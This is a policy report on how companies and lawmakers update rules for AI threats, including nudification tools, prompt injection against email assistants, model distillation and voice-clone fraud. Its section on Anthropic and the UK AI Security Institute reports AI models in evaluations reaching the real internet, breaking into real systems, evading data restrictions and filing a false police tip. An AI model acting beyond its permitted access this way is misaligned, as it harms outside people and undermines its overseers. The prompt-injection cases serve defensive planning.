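Minnesota tried to ban nudification tools before the EU ban took effect, but the law is now on hold. It bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic image that shows an intimate part the original did not. Companies could owe up to $500,000 per violation, and victims could sue for damages. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the state Senate passed the law unanimously and only one House member did not support it.

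xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the law restricts speech on the basis of its content and covers far too much of it, in breach of the First Amendment to the US Constitution.

Mike Masnick, who writes about technology law and is a harsh critic of Grok, thinks xAI is probably right. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, compares the law with an earlier Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images. The state's supreme court upheld that law in 2020 under "strict scrutiny", a test that a restriction on speech passes only if it serves a compelling public interest and is narrowly tailored to it. The court relied on several limits in the law:

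- it defined the images precisely and covered only private ones;
- the offender had to share the image intentionally;
- the person shown had not consented;
- seven exemptions protected uses such as journalism, medicine and education.

The new law has almost none of these limits. A later article by Masnick, *Judge* (2026), quotes xAI's complaint that the law omits consent, knowledge, distribution, any exemption for art or medicine, and any protection for companies that police misuse. The law's list of intimate parts includes the groin and the inner thigh. As the legal commentator Kathryn Tewson reads it, Grok would break the law if a woman uploaded a picture of herself in a sundress and Grok put her in a bikini at her request.

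Minnesota argues that the law is narrowly tailored to non-consensual AI-generated sexual images, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). The state says it acted against a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material from products like Grok. xAI replies that its image tool has "rigorous protections" against sexual images of real people. Masnick points out that child sexual abuse material was already illegal and that the new law is not limited to such material.

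The objection about consent is the strongest, because the state describes a law against non-consensual images while the text also covers consensual ones. The missing requirement of distribution is easier to defend. The 2020 case was about people who share images, whereas a law about tools is meant to stop an image before anyone can share it. The EU ban also applies before distribution, but it allows for both consent and safeguards:

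| Question | EU ban | Minnesota law |
|---|---|---|
| Does consent make the image lawful? | Yes, if it is explicit and specific | No provision for consent |
| Do good safeguards protect a general-purpose tool? | Yes, if they are reasonable and adequate | No such protection |
| Are there exceptions for medicine? | Yes | No |
| Are the groin and inner thigh intimate parts? | Not listed | Yes |

On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law but did not decide whether it was constitutional. He ruled mainly that xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) quotes him saying that the law addressed "undisputed harm" and that the constitutional issues "are complex". Masnick objects that less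 than three months is a normal time to prepare such a case.

Four weeks after that ruling, on 2 October, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it is unclear what the judges think of the free-speech argument. xAI had said it would suspend features for users in Minnesota, which suggests that the threat of fines can change what a large company offers. But the law had been in force for only two months, which is too short to show whether fewer people were harmed.

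### What has changed so far

The clearest early result, on the EU ban, is discouraging. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December. The tenth, which was subject to Estonian law, seemed to have closed. NewsIreland.EU reports that the research group Agora Digitale Transformation checked the sites for Green members of the European Parliament.

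The first-day check shows that most of these operators were not worried enough to leave before the ban took effect. It can't show whether the ban will work, because authorities have had no time to investigate anyone. The Greens had a political reason to commission the check, since they want faster enforcement, but anyone can easily test whether a website is online.

The same research found that the sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. If visits from the EU fall sharply from this baseline in the coming months while those from elsewhere do not, the ban is probably having an effect. Even if the ban ended all visits from the EU, the sites would keep about five sixths of their traffic, so some could block European visitors and continue operating.

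Large fines are a much greater threat to companies with offices, customers and a reputation in the EU than to an anonymous operator abroad. Authorities may therefore achieve more by putting pressure on the companies that bring visitors to nudification sites. The Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification tools. A Dutch study by Offlimits (2025), an organisation that works against online abuse, found no apps specifically for making nudes in Apple's and Google's stores, but a Google search immediately led to pages that listed and promoted nudification websites.

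Under its previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, Britain planned to go further by legislating against nudification tools and issuing guidance on having internet providers block sites that refuse to comply with the law, according to Digital Watch. Blocking would make a site harder to reach, but users could get around it with software that hides their location.

Some evidence suggests that prosecutors are using the criminal laws. Orrick reports that federal prosecutors in New York announced two arrests under the TAKE IT DOWN Act around the time the removal rule began. Masnick (2026), in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, reports that police have arrested several people for making child sexual abuse material with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. These arrests show that offenders can get caught, but they are not evidence that the laws deter others. The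 cases involving children mostly did not need a new law.

The removal rule is the hardest to judge, even though it has been in force for more than six months. No fine or lawsuit under it seems to have become public by early December. In late September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still explained to victims how to complain. The lack of fines and lawsuits could mean that platforms are complying, that investigations are still under way, or that the agency has not pursued platforms that break the rule.

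Data on removal times would help to settle whether the laws work. The FTC tells platforms to be ready to prove that they comply and suggests giving each request a number that the victim can track, so many platforms should have the records. A useful report would give the share of valid requests that each platform met within 48 hours, the number of requests it rejected, and the number of pictures it later restored. Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can tell how long a typical victim waits.

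## How can an organisation revise its own rules when a threat changes?

A company can change its own rules in an afternoon, whereas the EU took about eleven months to ban nudification tools. Knowing when to change the rules is harder, and so is avoiding a hurried ban that nobody tests or lifts. Agreeing on a procedure in advance helps, because an attack puts everyone under pressure.

### A cycle in seven steps

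1. List the AI systems in use and what each can do. "Email assistant" is too vague an entry. If the list records that the assistant reads outside mail, opens client files and loads images, the company can check a new warning against it in minutes.
2. Name the person who watches for warnings, and a deputy. Warnings arrive through many channels, and if the job belongs to everybody, each person may assume that someone else has read them.
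3. Define what triggers a review. Otherwise people tend to wait for proof of harm, which may come too late.
4. Impose a temporary restriction, with a condition for lifting it. This limits the damage while people investigate.
5. Choose a lasting control. It can be narrower than the temporary restriction, because the company now knows more.
6. Test the control against attacks and against ordinary work.
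7. Set a date to reconsider. Without one, a rule tends to stay in place until it fails.

A trigger works best when it leaves little to argue about. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's new monitoring tools should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying model activity. If nobody resolves the alert in that time, the tools should pause the activity automatically.

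Near-misses can also trigger a review of the rules. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends setting clear indicators and severity scores for both near-misses and incidents. But a company that uses AI agents shouldn't use the agencies' definition of a "control incident" as its only trigger. The definition covers agents that take significant actions without instructions, but it excludes actions that result from prompt injection, because the attacker gave an instruction. With that definition alone, the company would not review its rules after someone hijacked its email assistant through prompt injection.

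Outside publications can also prompt a review. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a new draft of its attack taxonomy focused on agents, with comments open until 18 December. A company that based its rules on the 2025 edition could check the draft for attacks it had missed.

### What NIST and ISO contribute

These steps aren't new, though the main frameworks don't put them in this order. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary guidance on AI risks in general. Version 1.0, from January 2023, is still current, but NIST is revising it.

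NIST also has a Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), which covers every kind of computer system. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, apply CSF 2.0 to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The profile is a preliminary draft, and the project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists it as under review after public comments. "AI" became "SI" in the name because US agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

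ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation. The table shows the closest match for each step. The CSF codes are the ones the draft profile builds on.

| Step | AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | CSF 2.0 | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List systems and permissions | Govern 1.6 | ID.AM-02, PR.AA-05 | Annex A.4 |
| Name who watches | Govern 2.1 | GV.RR-02 | Clause 5.3 |
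| Define triggers | Measure 3.1 | DE.AE-08 | Clause 8.2 |
| Restrict temporarily | Manage 2.4 | RS.MI-01 | Clause 10.2 |
| Choose a lasting control | Manage 1.3 | ID.RA-06 | Clause 8.3 |
| Test it | Measure 2.7 | ID.IM-02 | Clauses 9.1 and 10.2 |
| Set a date to reconsider | Govern 1.5 | GV.PO-02 | Clause 9.3 |

All three leave the organisation to set the difficult numbers, such as how quickly to restrict a system or how much risk to accept. An independent auditor can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001. Certification shows that the company has a working process for managing AI, but not that its email assistant can resist prompt injection.

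### An injection flaw in the email assistant

Northmere is an invented company with 300 employees that settles vehicle damage claims for insurers. Its email assistant reads outside mail, looks up client files and sends replies. Northmere also sells access to its own AI model, which estimates repair costs.

The assistant's supplier warns that a planted line in an email can make the assistant attach a client file to a message and send it to a stranger. Northmere's triggers include any credible report of a flaw in a product it uses, so nobody has to show that criminals have exploited this one. Within an hour, the security manager stops the assistant from sending mail or loading outside images, but staff can still use it to read and draft.

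The old rule, "Staff must not use the assistant on suspicious emails", could not have worked because the assistant reads each message before any employee does.

To choose a lasting control, the manager estimates how often an attack would succeed. Northmere receives 2,000 outside emails a day. The manager guesses that 1 in 10,000 is hostile and that 2% of the hostile ones work:

2,000 × 365 × 0.0001 × 0.02 = 1.46 compromises a year

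If these happened independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a year would be 1 − e^−1.46, or about 77%.

The supplier offers an update that should halve the success rate. Northmere could also permanently remove the assistant's permission to send anything out. The assistant could still obey planted text, but attackers would find it harder to get data out of the company, though they might still succeed through a less obvious route, as in EchoLeak. The table assumes that every compromise is an attempt to steal data and that, with that permission removed, one in ten would still succeed through a route Northmere had missed. The low and high success rates are the lowest and highest from the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues.

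| Case | Hostile emails | Success rate | Leaks a year now | With the success rate halved | With the permission removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Central | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| High | 1 in 1,000 | 8.5% | 62 | 31 | 6 |

The high estimate is about 1,700 times the low one, so Northmere has little idea how many leaks to expect. It can still compare the two controls, because the update prevents half of the leaks, however many there are, and removing the permission prevents nine tenths. Northmere can do both, but if it chooses one, the update would be better only if data could get out some other way in more than half of the compromises.

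The uncertain numbers matter much more when Northmere asks whether the protection is worth the trouble. If the assistant used to send 300 replies a day and an employee needs 20 seconds to check and send each one, the restriction adds 100 minutes of work a day, or about 417 hours over 250 working days. In the central case, that is roughly 320 hours for each leak prevented, which may well be acceptable for files that contain people's addresses and bank details. In the low case, it is nearly 13,000 hours per leak, which would be very hard to justify.

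A narrower control avoids much of this work. Most of the assistant's replies go to people already involved in a claim, so Northmere could let it write to them and nobody else. Letting it answer whoever sent the email would be no use, because the attacker is one of the senders. The new rule is:

> The assistant may send mail only to addresses that an employee has entered in the claim file. It may not change those addresses, load outside images or open links. Employees check and send all other replies. The security manager tests these limits after every supplier update and reviews this rule on 1 March.

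The mail server enforces the limit, so it holds even when the assistant obeys a hostile email. To test the limit, the manager sends harmless planted instructions to a practice mailbox and checks that nothing gets out. The manager also counts how many genuine replies the server blocks.

A hijacked assistant could still leave a deadline out of a summary, a risk the calculation doesn't cover. The yearly average is also a poor guide to when leaks will happen. Northmere might have none for several years and then a dozen in a day, because an attacker who finds wording that works could send it to hundreds of the company's addresses in one morning.

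### Bulk queries to the company's own model

Northmere's second warning comes from its own logs, which show 60 new accounts each sending about 900 queries a day to the repair model. The accounts share three payment cards, and the claims they describe differ in only one detail at a time.

The old rule was: "No account may send more than 1,000 queries a day." Every account is obeying it, and together they send 54,000.

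Northmere's trigger is any group of linked accounts that sends more than 5,000 queries a day. For three days, it limits the whole group to 1,000 while an employee tries to reach the owners. It does not close the accounts yet, because a large insurer might be testing the model before signing a contract. Nobody answers the calls, and the new rule is:

> The daily limit of 1,000 queries applies to all accounts that share an owner or a payment method. Customers who need more must name someone we can call. The model rounds its estimates to the nearest £10. We will review this rule in three months.

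The rounding makes it harder to calculate the model's exact parameters but does little against distillation. The combined limit restricts the scale of the copying, at least until the copiers get more payment cards. The review therefore comes after only three months.

Northmere can test the limit before it takes effect by applying it to old logs. If the limit would have blocked six of the company's 400 established customers, an employee can call those six and raise their limits in advance. An employee can also, with permission, act as someone trying to copy the model and see how much data they can collect before anyone notices.

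### A cloned voice asks for a payment

A finance clerk at Northmere gets a call from someone who sounds exactly like the finance director and wants £48,000 sent to a new supplier before noon. The clerk can't find the supplier in the records and asks a colleague, who has just seen the director in a meeting. Northmere loses no money, but near-misses are on its list of events that trigger a review of its rules.

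The old rule was: "The finance director must approve payments over £10,000 by phone." It relied on the very thing the fraudster could imitate. For a week, Northmere pays no new accounts unless the director approves the payment in person. The lasting rule is:

> Before paying a new account or changing a supplier's bank details, the clerk must call the person who made the request, using the number in the staff directory. A second clerk must then approve the payment. Nobody, including the finance director, may waive this rule.

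The last sentence matters because a fraudster who sounds like the director will probably try to waive the rule. In a drill, the real director can call with an urgent request and see whether the clerk hangs up and rings back. A clerk who delays a genuine payment this way should be thanked. A yearly review is enough for this rule because the call-back works however good cloned voices become.

### How Google revises its defences

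Google runs a continuous version of this cycle for Workspace, its set of office programs. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes four ways Google learns of new attacks: human testers, automated testing, outside researchers who receive rewards, and public reports. Google staff reproduce each attack, check whether they already know of it, classify it and assign it to someone. Attacks from all four sources go into a single catalogue, so a weakness reported by an outsider is less likely to get lost between teams.

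Google can quickly change settings that control which tools the assistant may combine, which links it may include and when it must ask the user. Retraining a filter or the model takes longer. For that, Google uses software to generate variations on the new attack and keeps some out of the training data for testing. It then runs simulated attacks on programs such as Gmail with the new defence on and off.

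That comparison is a good way to tell whether the defence made the difference, and smaller companies could copy it. How well Google's defences work is less clear. Gavish writes that model training has lowered the attack success rate but gives no figures. The article says generation of artificial attack data rose by 75%, but that measures Google's effort more than its users' safety. The variations also start from attacks Google has already found, so they may not match what an attacker who adapts to the defence would try.

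### Anthropic's suspensions of internet access

Anthropic's revisions in 2026 show how several of the steps can go wrong. On 23 July, the company began searching its records of cybersecurity tests, in which models attack simulated systems. It found signs that Claude might have reached the real internet and stopped all these tests the same day. It soon reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems.

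The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but nobody had checked this, and a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had relied largely on the environment's configuration when it needed several layers of defence.

Before restarting its internal tests, Anthropic added a monitor that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. Prompts must now use instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", that still make sense if the connection turns out to be open.

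Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some records, which staff found in August while preparing material for an outside review. Those records included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as severe. A smaller organisation can guard against the same mistake by adding a known example to its logs and checking that the search finds it.

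People can also fail to act on a correct warning. In a separate review of its training environments, Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some valid warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings.

The second revision came in October, after Anthropic extended its search to tests that deliberately give Claude internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a software flaw on a server, submitted sensitive forms and got around restrictions on data. The company considered these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It still suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts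 web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

This restriction has a condition for ending it, which is better than an open-ended ban. But Rijo notes that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of test runs in which they occurred, so outsiders have no baseline for judging whether the monitoring has become reliable. Anthropic says the new tool blocked every case in the report. That test is necessary but easy, because the company already knew about those cases.

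In one of them, on 18 July, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had not yet made any of these changes, so the tip is not evidence that they failed. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later. The tip probably did little harm, because the police website had marked it as spam and never passed it on, but neither organisation noticed it for weeks.

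People outside an organisation sometimes notice a problem before it does. According to Rijo, the operator of a link-shortening service contacted Anthropic about Claude's use of it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving affected outsiders a way to report such problems, which could be as simple as an email address that somebody reads every day.

### A change at a government institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also changed a rule after an incident. It used to allow internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. In nine of 43 runs of one evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report on 4 August and has since stopped allowing access by default, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

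Testers now have to justify using an internet connection, whereas under the old rule they had to justify cutting it when they saw a danger. Some skills are hard to test without the internet, so exceptions will be necessary. Anthropic's guidance for partners makes these exceptions depend on whether the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds.

### How common is this in practice?

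Advice on revising AI rules is much more common than evidence that organisations do it. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, which studied organisations that had suffered a breach, found that 63% had no AI governance policy or were still developing one. Of those that had a policy, only 34% regularly checked for AI tools that staff were using without approval. These figures suggest that about one in eight had both a policy and regular checks. The organisations studied may have been worse prepared than most, and IBM sells AI governance software, which gives it a reason to publicise the gaps.

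NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. They discussed gaps in how organisations prepare for and respond to AI incidents. NIST plans further work, including clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, companies that deploy models, and users. This suggests that the second step of the cycle, naming who is responsible, is still a problem between organisations as well as inside them. But the participants chose to attend, so their views can't show how common any gap is.

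Audits could eventually provide better evidence. The OCC, which regulates national banks in the US, published a framework in 2026 for examining how banks use AI. It covers permitted uses, risk levels, testing and internal audit. Examiners can ask a bank for proof instead of relying on its survey answers. However, the OCC keeps its reports on individual banks confidential, so the public would benefit only if it released overall results.

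### Tired staff and hidden use

Frequent rule changes can wear people out and lead them to take shortcuts. Many organisations used to make staff change their passwords every few months. NIST advised against this in 2017, partly because people responded with small, predictable changes, such as adding one to the number at the end.

An organisation should make rule changes in software wherever possible. Northmere revised three rules, but the mail server enforces most of the first and the query system enforces the second, so only the finance clerks have to learn a new habit. Changes that aren't urgent can wait for a regular date, so that staff get one clear message instead of several.

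When an organisation bans a tool, staff may keep using it in secret. In May 2023, Bloomberg reported that Samsung had barred staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices after an employee uploaded sensitive code. Samsung called the restriction temporary while it prepared a secure way to use such tools. The ban was understandable, but an employee who finds these tools useful could use them on a personal phone, where the company has no logs and no control over what they share.

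An organisation should therefore offer an approved alternative as soon as it can, and let staff admit to unapproved use without punishment. Without this amnesty, the list of AI systems in the first step will leave out the ones the organisation knows least about, so it is worth offering even though it may feel like rewarding people for breaking the rules.

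## How can laws and standards keep up with new threats?

A legislature, unlike a company, writes rules for everyone and may need years to correct a mistake. Governments have responded to the three threats at very different speeds, and no country is known to have a binding rule specifically for prompt injection.

| | Prompt injection | Model copying | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public demonstration | September 2022: users make chatbots ignore their developers' instructions | 2016: researchers copy simple models by querying them | Late 2017: a Reddit user posts face-swapped pornography |
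| First official guidance | August 2023: a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | By January 2024: NIST's attack taxonomy. September 2026: US advisory on distillation | March 2021: an FBI warning to companies about synthetic media |
| First binding rule aimed at it | None known | None known for distillation. August 2025: EU duty to secure the most capable models | July 2019: Virginia's ban on sharing them |
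| First enforcement | None known | None known for distillation | By 2021: arrests in South Korea |

These are the earliest well-documented examples, but there may be earlier local ones. The table leaves out deepfake fraud and the theft of model weights because older fraud and trade-secret laws already covered them.

For sexual deepfakes, the law came before the guidance. Virginia already had a law against sharing intimate images without consent, so it only had to extend that law to fake images. It did so about a year and a half after the first deepfake videos appeared on Reddit. Congress took more than seven years to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

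### Do visible victims speed things up?

Visible victims seem to help bills advance, but they are not enough to make them law. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of AI bills in the US Congress, shows only one that had become law by 3 August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible, passed the Senate on 13 January, 13 days after interest in Grok's images surged, but the House had not passed it by August.

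Fraud victims are visible too, yet at least four bills on the tracker about AI fraud or impersonation had not advanced past introduction. Fraud is already a crime, so a new law would add less. Fraudsters are also often abroad, where a longer sentence is unlikely to deter them.

A threat with an identifiable culprit can attract attention quickly. Large companies named the suspects they accused of model copying, and a House committee approved the bill on it about ten weeks after OpenAI's memo accused DeepSeek, though the bill then stalled.

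Whether a remedy exists probably matters most. Lawmakers can order a platform to delete a picture or a toolmaker to block a request, because both are able to comply. Nobody knows how to make a language model reliably ignore hostile text, so a law that demanded this would either go unenforced or ban most agents. Prompt injection also has few known victims and hardly any known culprits, and with only three threats to compare, we can't tell how much each factor contributes.

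### Official advice on agent security

The most detailed joint advice on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain wrote. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

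In one of the agencies' examples, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. It gives the agent access to finances, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only when the agent first goes into service. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. The agencies warn against checking permissions only at the start, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.

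This advice fits the evidence on defences, since a limit on permissions still works after hostile text has misled the model. But a company that followed it literally could hardly use an email assistant, because ordinary business mail often contains sensitive information. Many companies will probably find the advice too strict and set their own limits.

In the US, much of the technical work takes place at NIST. On 8 January, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published a notice asking outsiders for ways to measure and improve the security of AI agents, and listed hijacking among the dangers. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on how to identify agents and control what they may do. The November draft of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has a separate index of attacks on agents, and NIST intends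 the taxonomy to inform later standards and practice guides.

The centre is in a weak position. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some hope this will bring the centre more money and influence, while critics fear that politics or the technology industry will affect its findings.

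### What is binding, and on whom?

None of this guidance is binding on private companies. The ten practices for incidents with rogue agents that NIST, CISA and NSA published in October are also voluntary, as Townsend notes in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The closest thing to a binding rule on prompt injection is a set of more general duties, of which the EU has several:

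| EU rule | Who has to comply | What it requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers of AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring | Resist outsiders' attempts to alter how the system behaves | 2 December 2027 for most such uses |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of the most capable models | Test the model against attacks, reduce large-scale risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
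| General Data Protection Regulation | Organisations that handle personal data | Security appropriate to the risk | May 2018 |

The high-risk rule would cover a hidden instruction in a CV aimed at a recruiter's AI system, but not one aimed at an ordinary email assistant, which is not a high-risk system under the act. The EU has also postponed the rule's start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

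The rules for the most capable models come with a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused and has to show compliance in some other way. The code's security commitments are mainly about preventing theft of model weights and are less relevant to prompt injection.

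A European company whose AI assistant sends a client's file to a stranger is more likely to hear from a data protection authority than from anyone enforcing the AI Act. That authority would ask whether the company had taken reasonable precautions, and official guidance, though not law, could influence its answer.

### Six ways to keep a rule current

Lawmakers can write a broad definition and let regulators apply it to new technology. A US law from 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that this phrase covers AI voice clones. A legislature would have struggled to act that fast. But courts ultimately decide what a definition means, and in 2025 the US Supreme Court held that trial courts don't have to accept the commission's reading of this law.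 The $6 million fine over the fake Biden calls was for false caller ID, under a different law.

Another option is a list that an agency can amend. A 2021 directive required US civilian federal agencies to fix any flaw on CISA's list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, so CISA creates a new duty each time it adds an entry. It does so regularly, as with the marimo flaw in April 2026. The EU's AI Act similarly lets the Commission add uses to the list of high-risk systems unless Parliament or the member states object, though the Commission is not known to have done so. The act gives it no such power over the list of banned practices, so the ban on nudification tools needed a new law.

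Scheduled reviews are meant to catch rules that have gone out of date. As passed in 2024, the AI Act required the Commission to check once a year whether the list of banned practices needed changing. Lawmakers introduced the nudification ban outside this process, by adding it to a bill on another subject. The act sets no review date for the code of practice and only directs the Commission's AI Office to encourage revisions, particularly as new standards appear. California's SB 53 requires yearly advice on whether its definitions of frontier models and developers are still right, but the first round is not due until January 2027.

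Incident reports can show lawmakers what a rule has missed if the reporting duty covers the right events. Under California's SB 53 as passed, a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A theft that caused no visible harm might never appear in the state's figures. The EU's code of practice is better here because signatories must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. California will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027, so the public can't yet judge what the state has learned.

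An expiry date forces lawmakers to decide whether to keep a law. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange warnings about attacks, was due to expire at the end of September 2025. Congress missed the deadline during a budget dispute, and the protections lapsed for about six weeks before Congress revived the law for short periods. As of spring 2026, it was due to expire on 30 September, and Just Security suggested using the renewal to protect companies that share evidence of distillation. The 2025 lapse had nothing to do with whether the law worked. The main weakness of expiry dates is that a useful law can lapse because an unrelated dispute delays its renewal.

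Finally, regulators can run sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under supervision. Under the AI Act, a company in a sandbox is still liable for harm to others, but authorities can't fine it for breaking the act if it follows the agreed plan in good faith. Spain opened a sandbox early and chose 12 projects in 2025. The EU's 2026 amendments add an EU-level sandbox, according to the press release *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*. Such trials could show how much useful work an agent can do with narrow permissions. They are less suited to deepfake abuse because the operators of nudification sites are unlikely to take part.

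### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can still change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Prompt injection fits this description well. A lawmaker who heard about it in 2022 would have seen chatbots producing silly text, and a rule written for those chatbots would probably not have covered agents with access to a mailbox. Companies have since built products that are useful because they combine private data, outside text and the ability to act. A rule that separated these three now would break many of those products.

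No one can recall deepfake nudification models that people have already downloaded, but xAI was able to restrict Grok's public account within two weeks because it controlled the tool centrally. Lawmakers can therefore still have leverage after a technology has spread, if most people use it through a few large services.

Someone has to require data or pay to collect it, because time alone won't fill the gaps in what is known. For example, figures on removal times under the TAKE IT DOWN Act are missing.

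### How often do governments plan to learn?

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programmes that had found a way round this. They used the term "planned adaptation" for a programme that commits in advance to reconsidering a rule and makes a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review.

The researchers started with 32 reported efforts to review existing rules, mostly on health, safety and the environment. More than half failed a basic check of whether the review had happened and had led to real changes. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone had kept them. Other programmes changed rules without gathering new evidence, or gathered evidence that led to no changes. The road safety agency, for instance, studied the effects of its past rules,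 but its staff knew of no case where it had used the studies to adjust those rules.

Five programmes were left, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. That is about one in six, but the share of all regulation would be far smaller, because the researchers looked only at efforts that already claimed to involve review. They found cases partly through personal contacts and acknowledged that they might have missed some. The survey covers only the US and is 16 years old, so it is better evidence of how planned adaptation works than of how common it is today.

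The air pollution programme is the most developed. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standards every five years and paid for research timed to inform the reviews of fine particles. The agency originally measured all the particles in the air. After studies showed small ones did more harm, it switched to particles under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5. It often missed the five-year deadline, and some reviews began only after lawsuits. Even so, the schedule gave researchers and their funders a reason to study the harm particles do, because they knew the agency would use the findings.

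In all five programmes, one group assessed the evidence and a separate group decided on the rule. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents, but another agency regulates aircraft. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 aircraft failed in flight and critics said officials had resisted the board's recommendations. The board also studies near-misses. Authorities have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations.

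AI has no board with the power to investigate any serious incident and publish its findings. NIST's centre could have taken on part of that role, but it now publishes nothing and has moved closer to the White House. The work of McCray and colleagues suggests that this is the wrong direction, though they did not test whether separation made the five programmes succeed.

Outsiders, usually Congress, had to impose planned adaptation on the agencies. The agencies had some good reasons to be reluctant. A rule is harder to enforce if everyone expects it to change, a reversal can look like weakness, and reviewing old rules takes money away from writing new ones. The regulated companies and their critics didn't campaign for reviews either, perhaps because companies prefer a poor but stable rule to one that keeps changing.

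Interest in the idea has since spread beyond pollution and air safety. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), the report of a 2016 conference, discusses applying it to self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

### Speed against quality

The best argument for acting fast is that some harm, such as the spread of a fake nude, is permanent. Legislators can also fix a flawed law later, and companies can change a product more cheaply before millions of people depend on it.

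A hurried law can fail the people it is supposed to protect. Minnesota's ban on nudification tools is now on hold. If the courts strike it down, victims will have waited longer for protection than if the legislature had taken a few more months to add an exception for consent. A broad law can also catch people who did nothing harmful, such as a foreign academic whom the bill on model copying could label an attacker.

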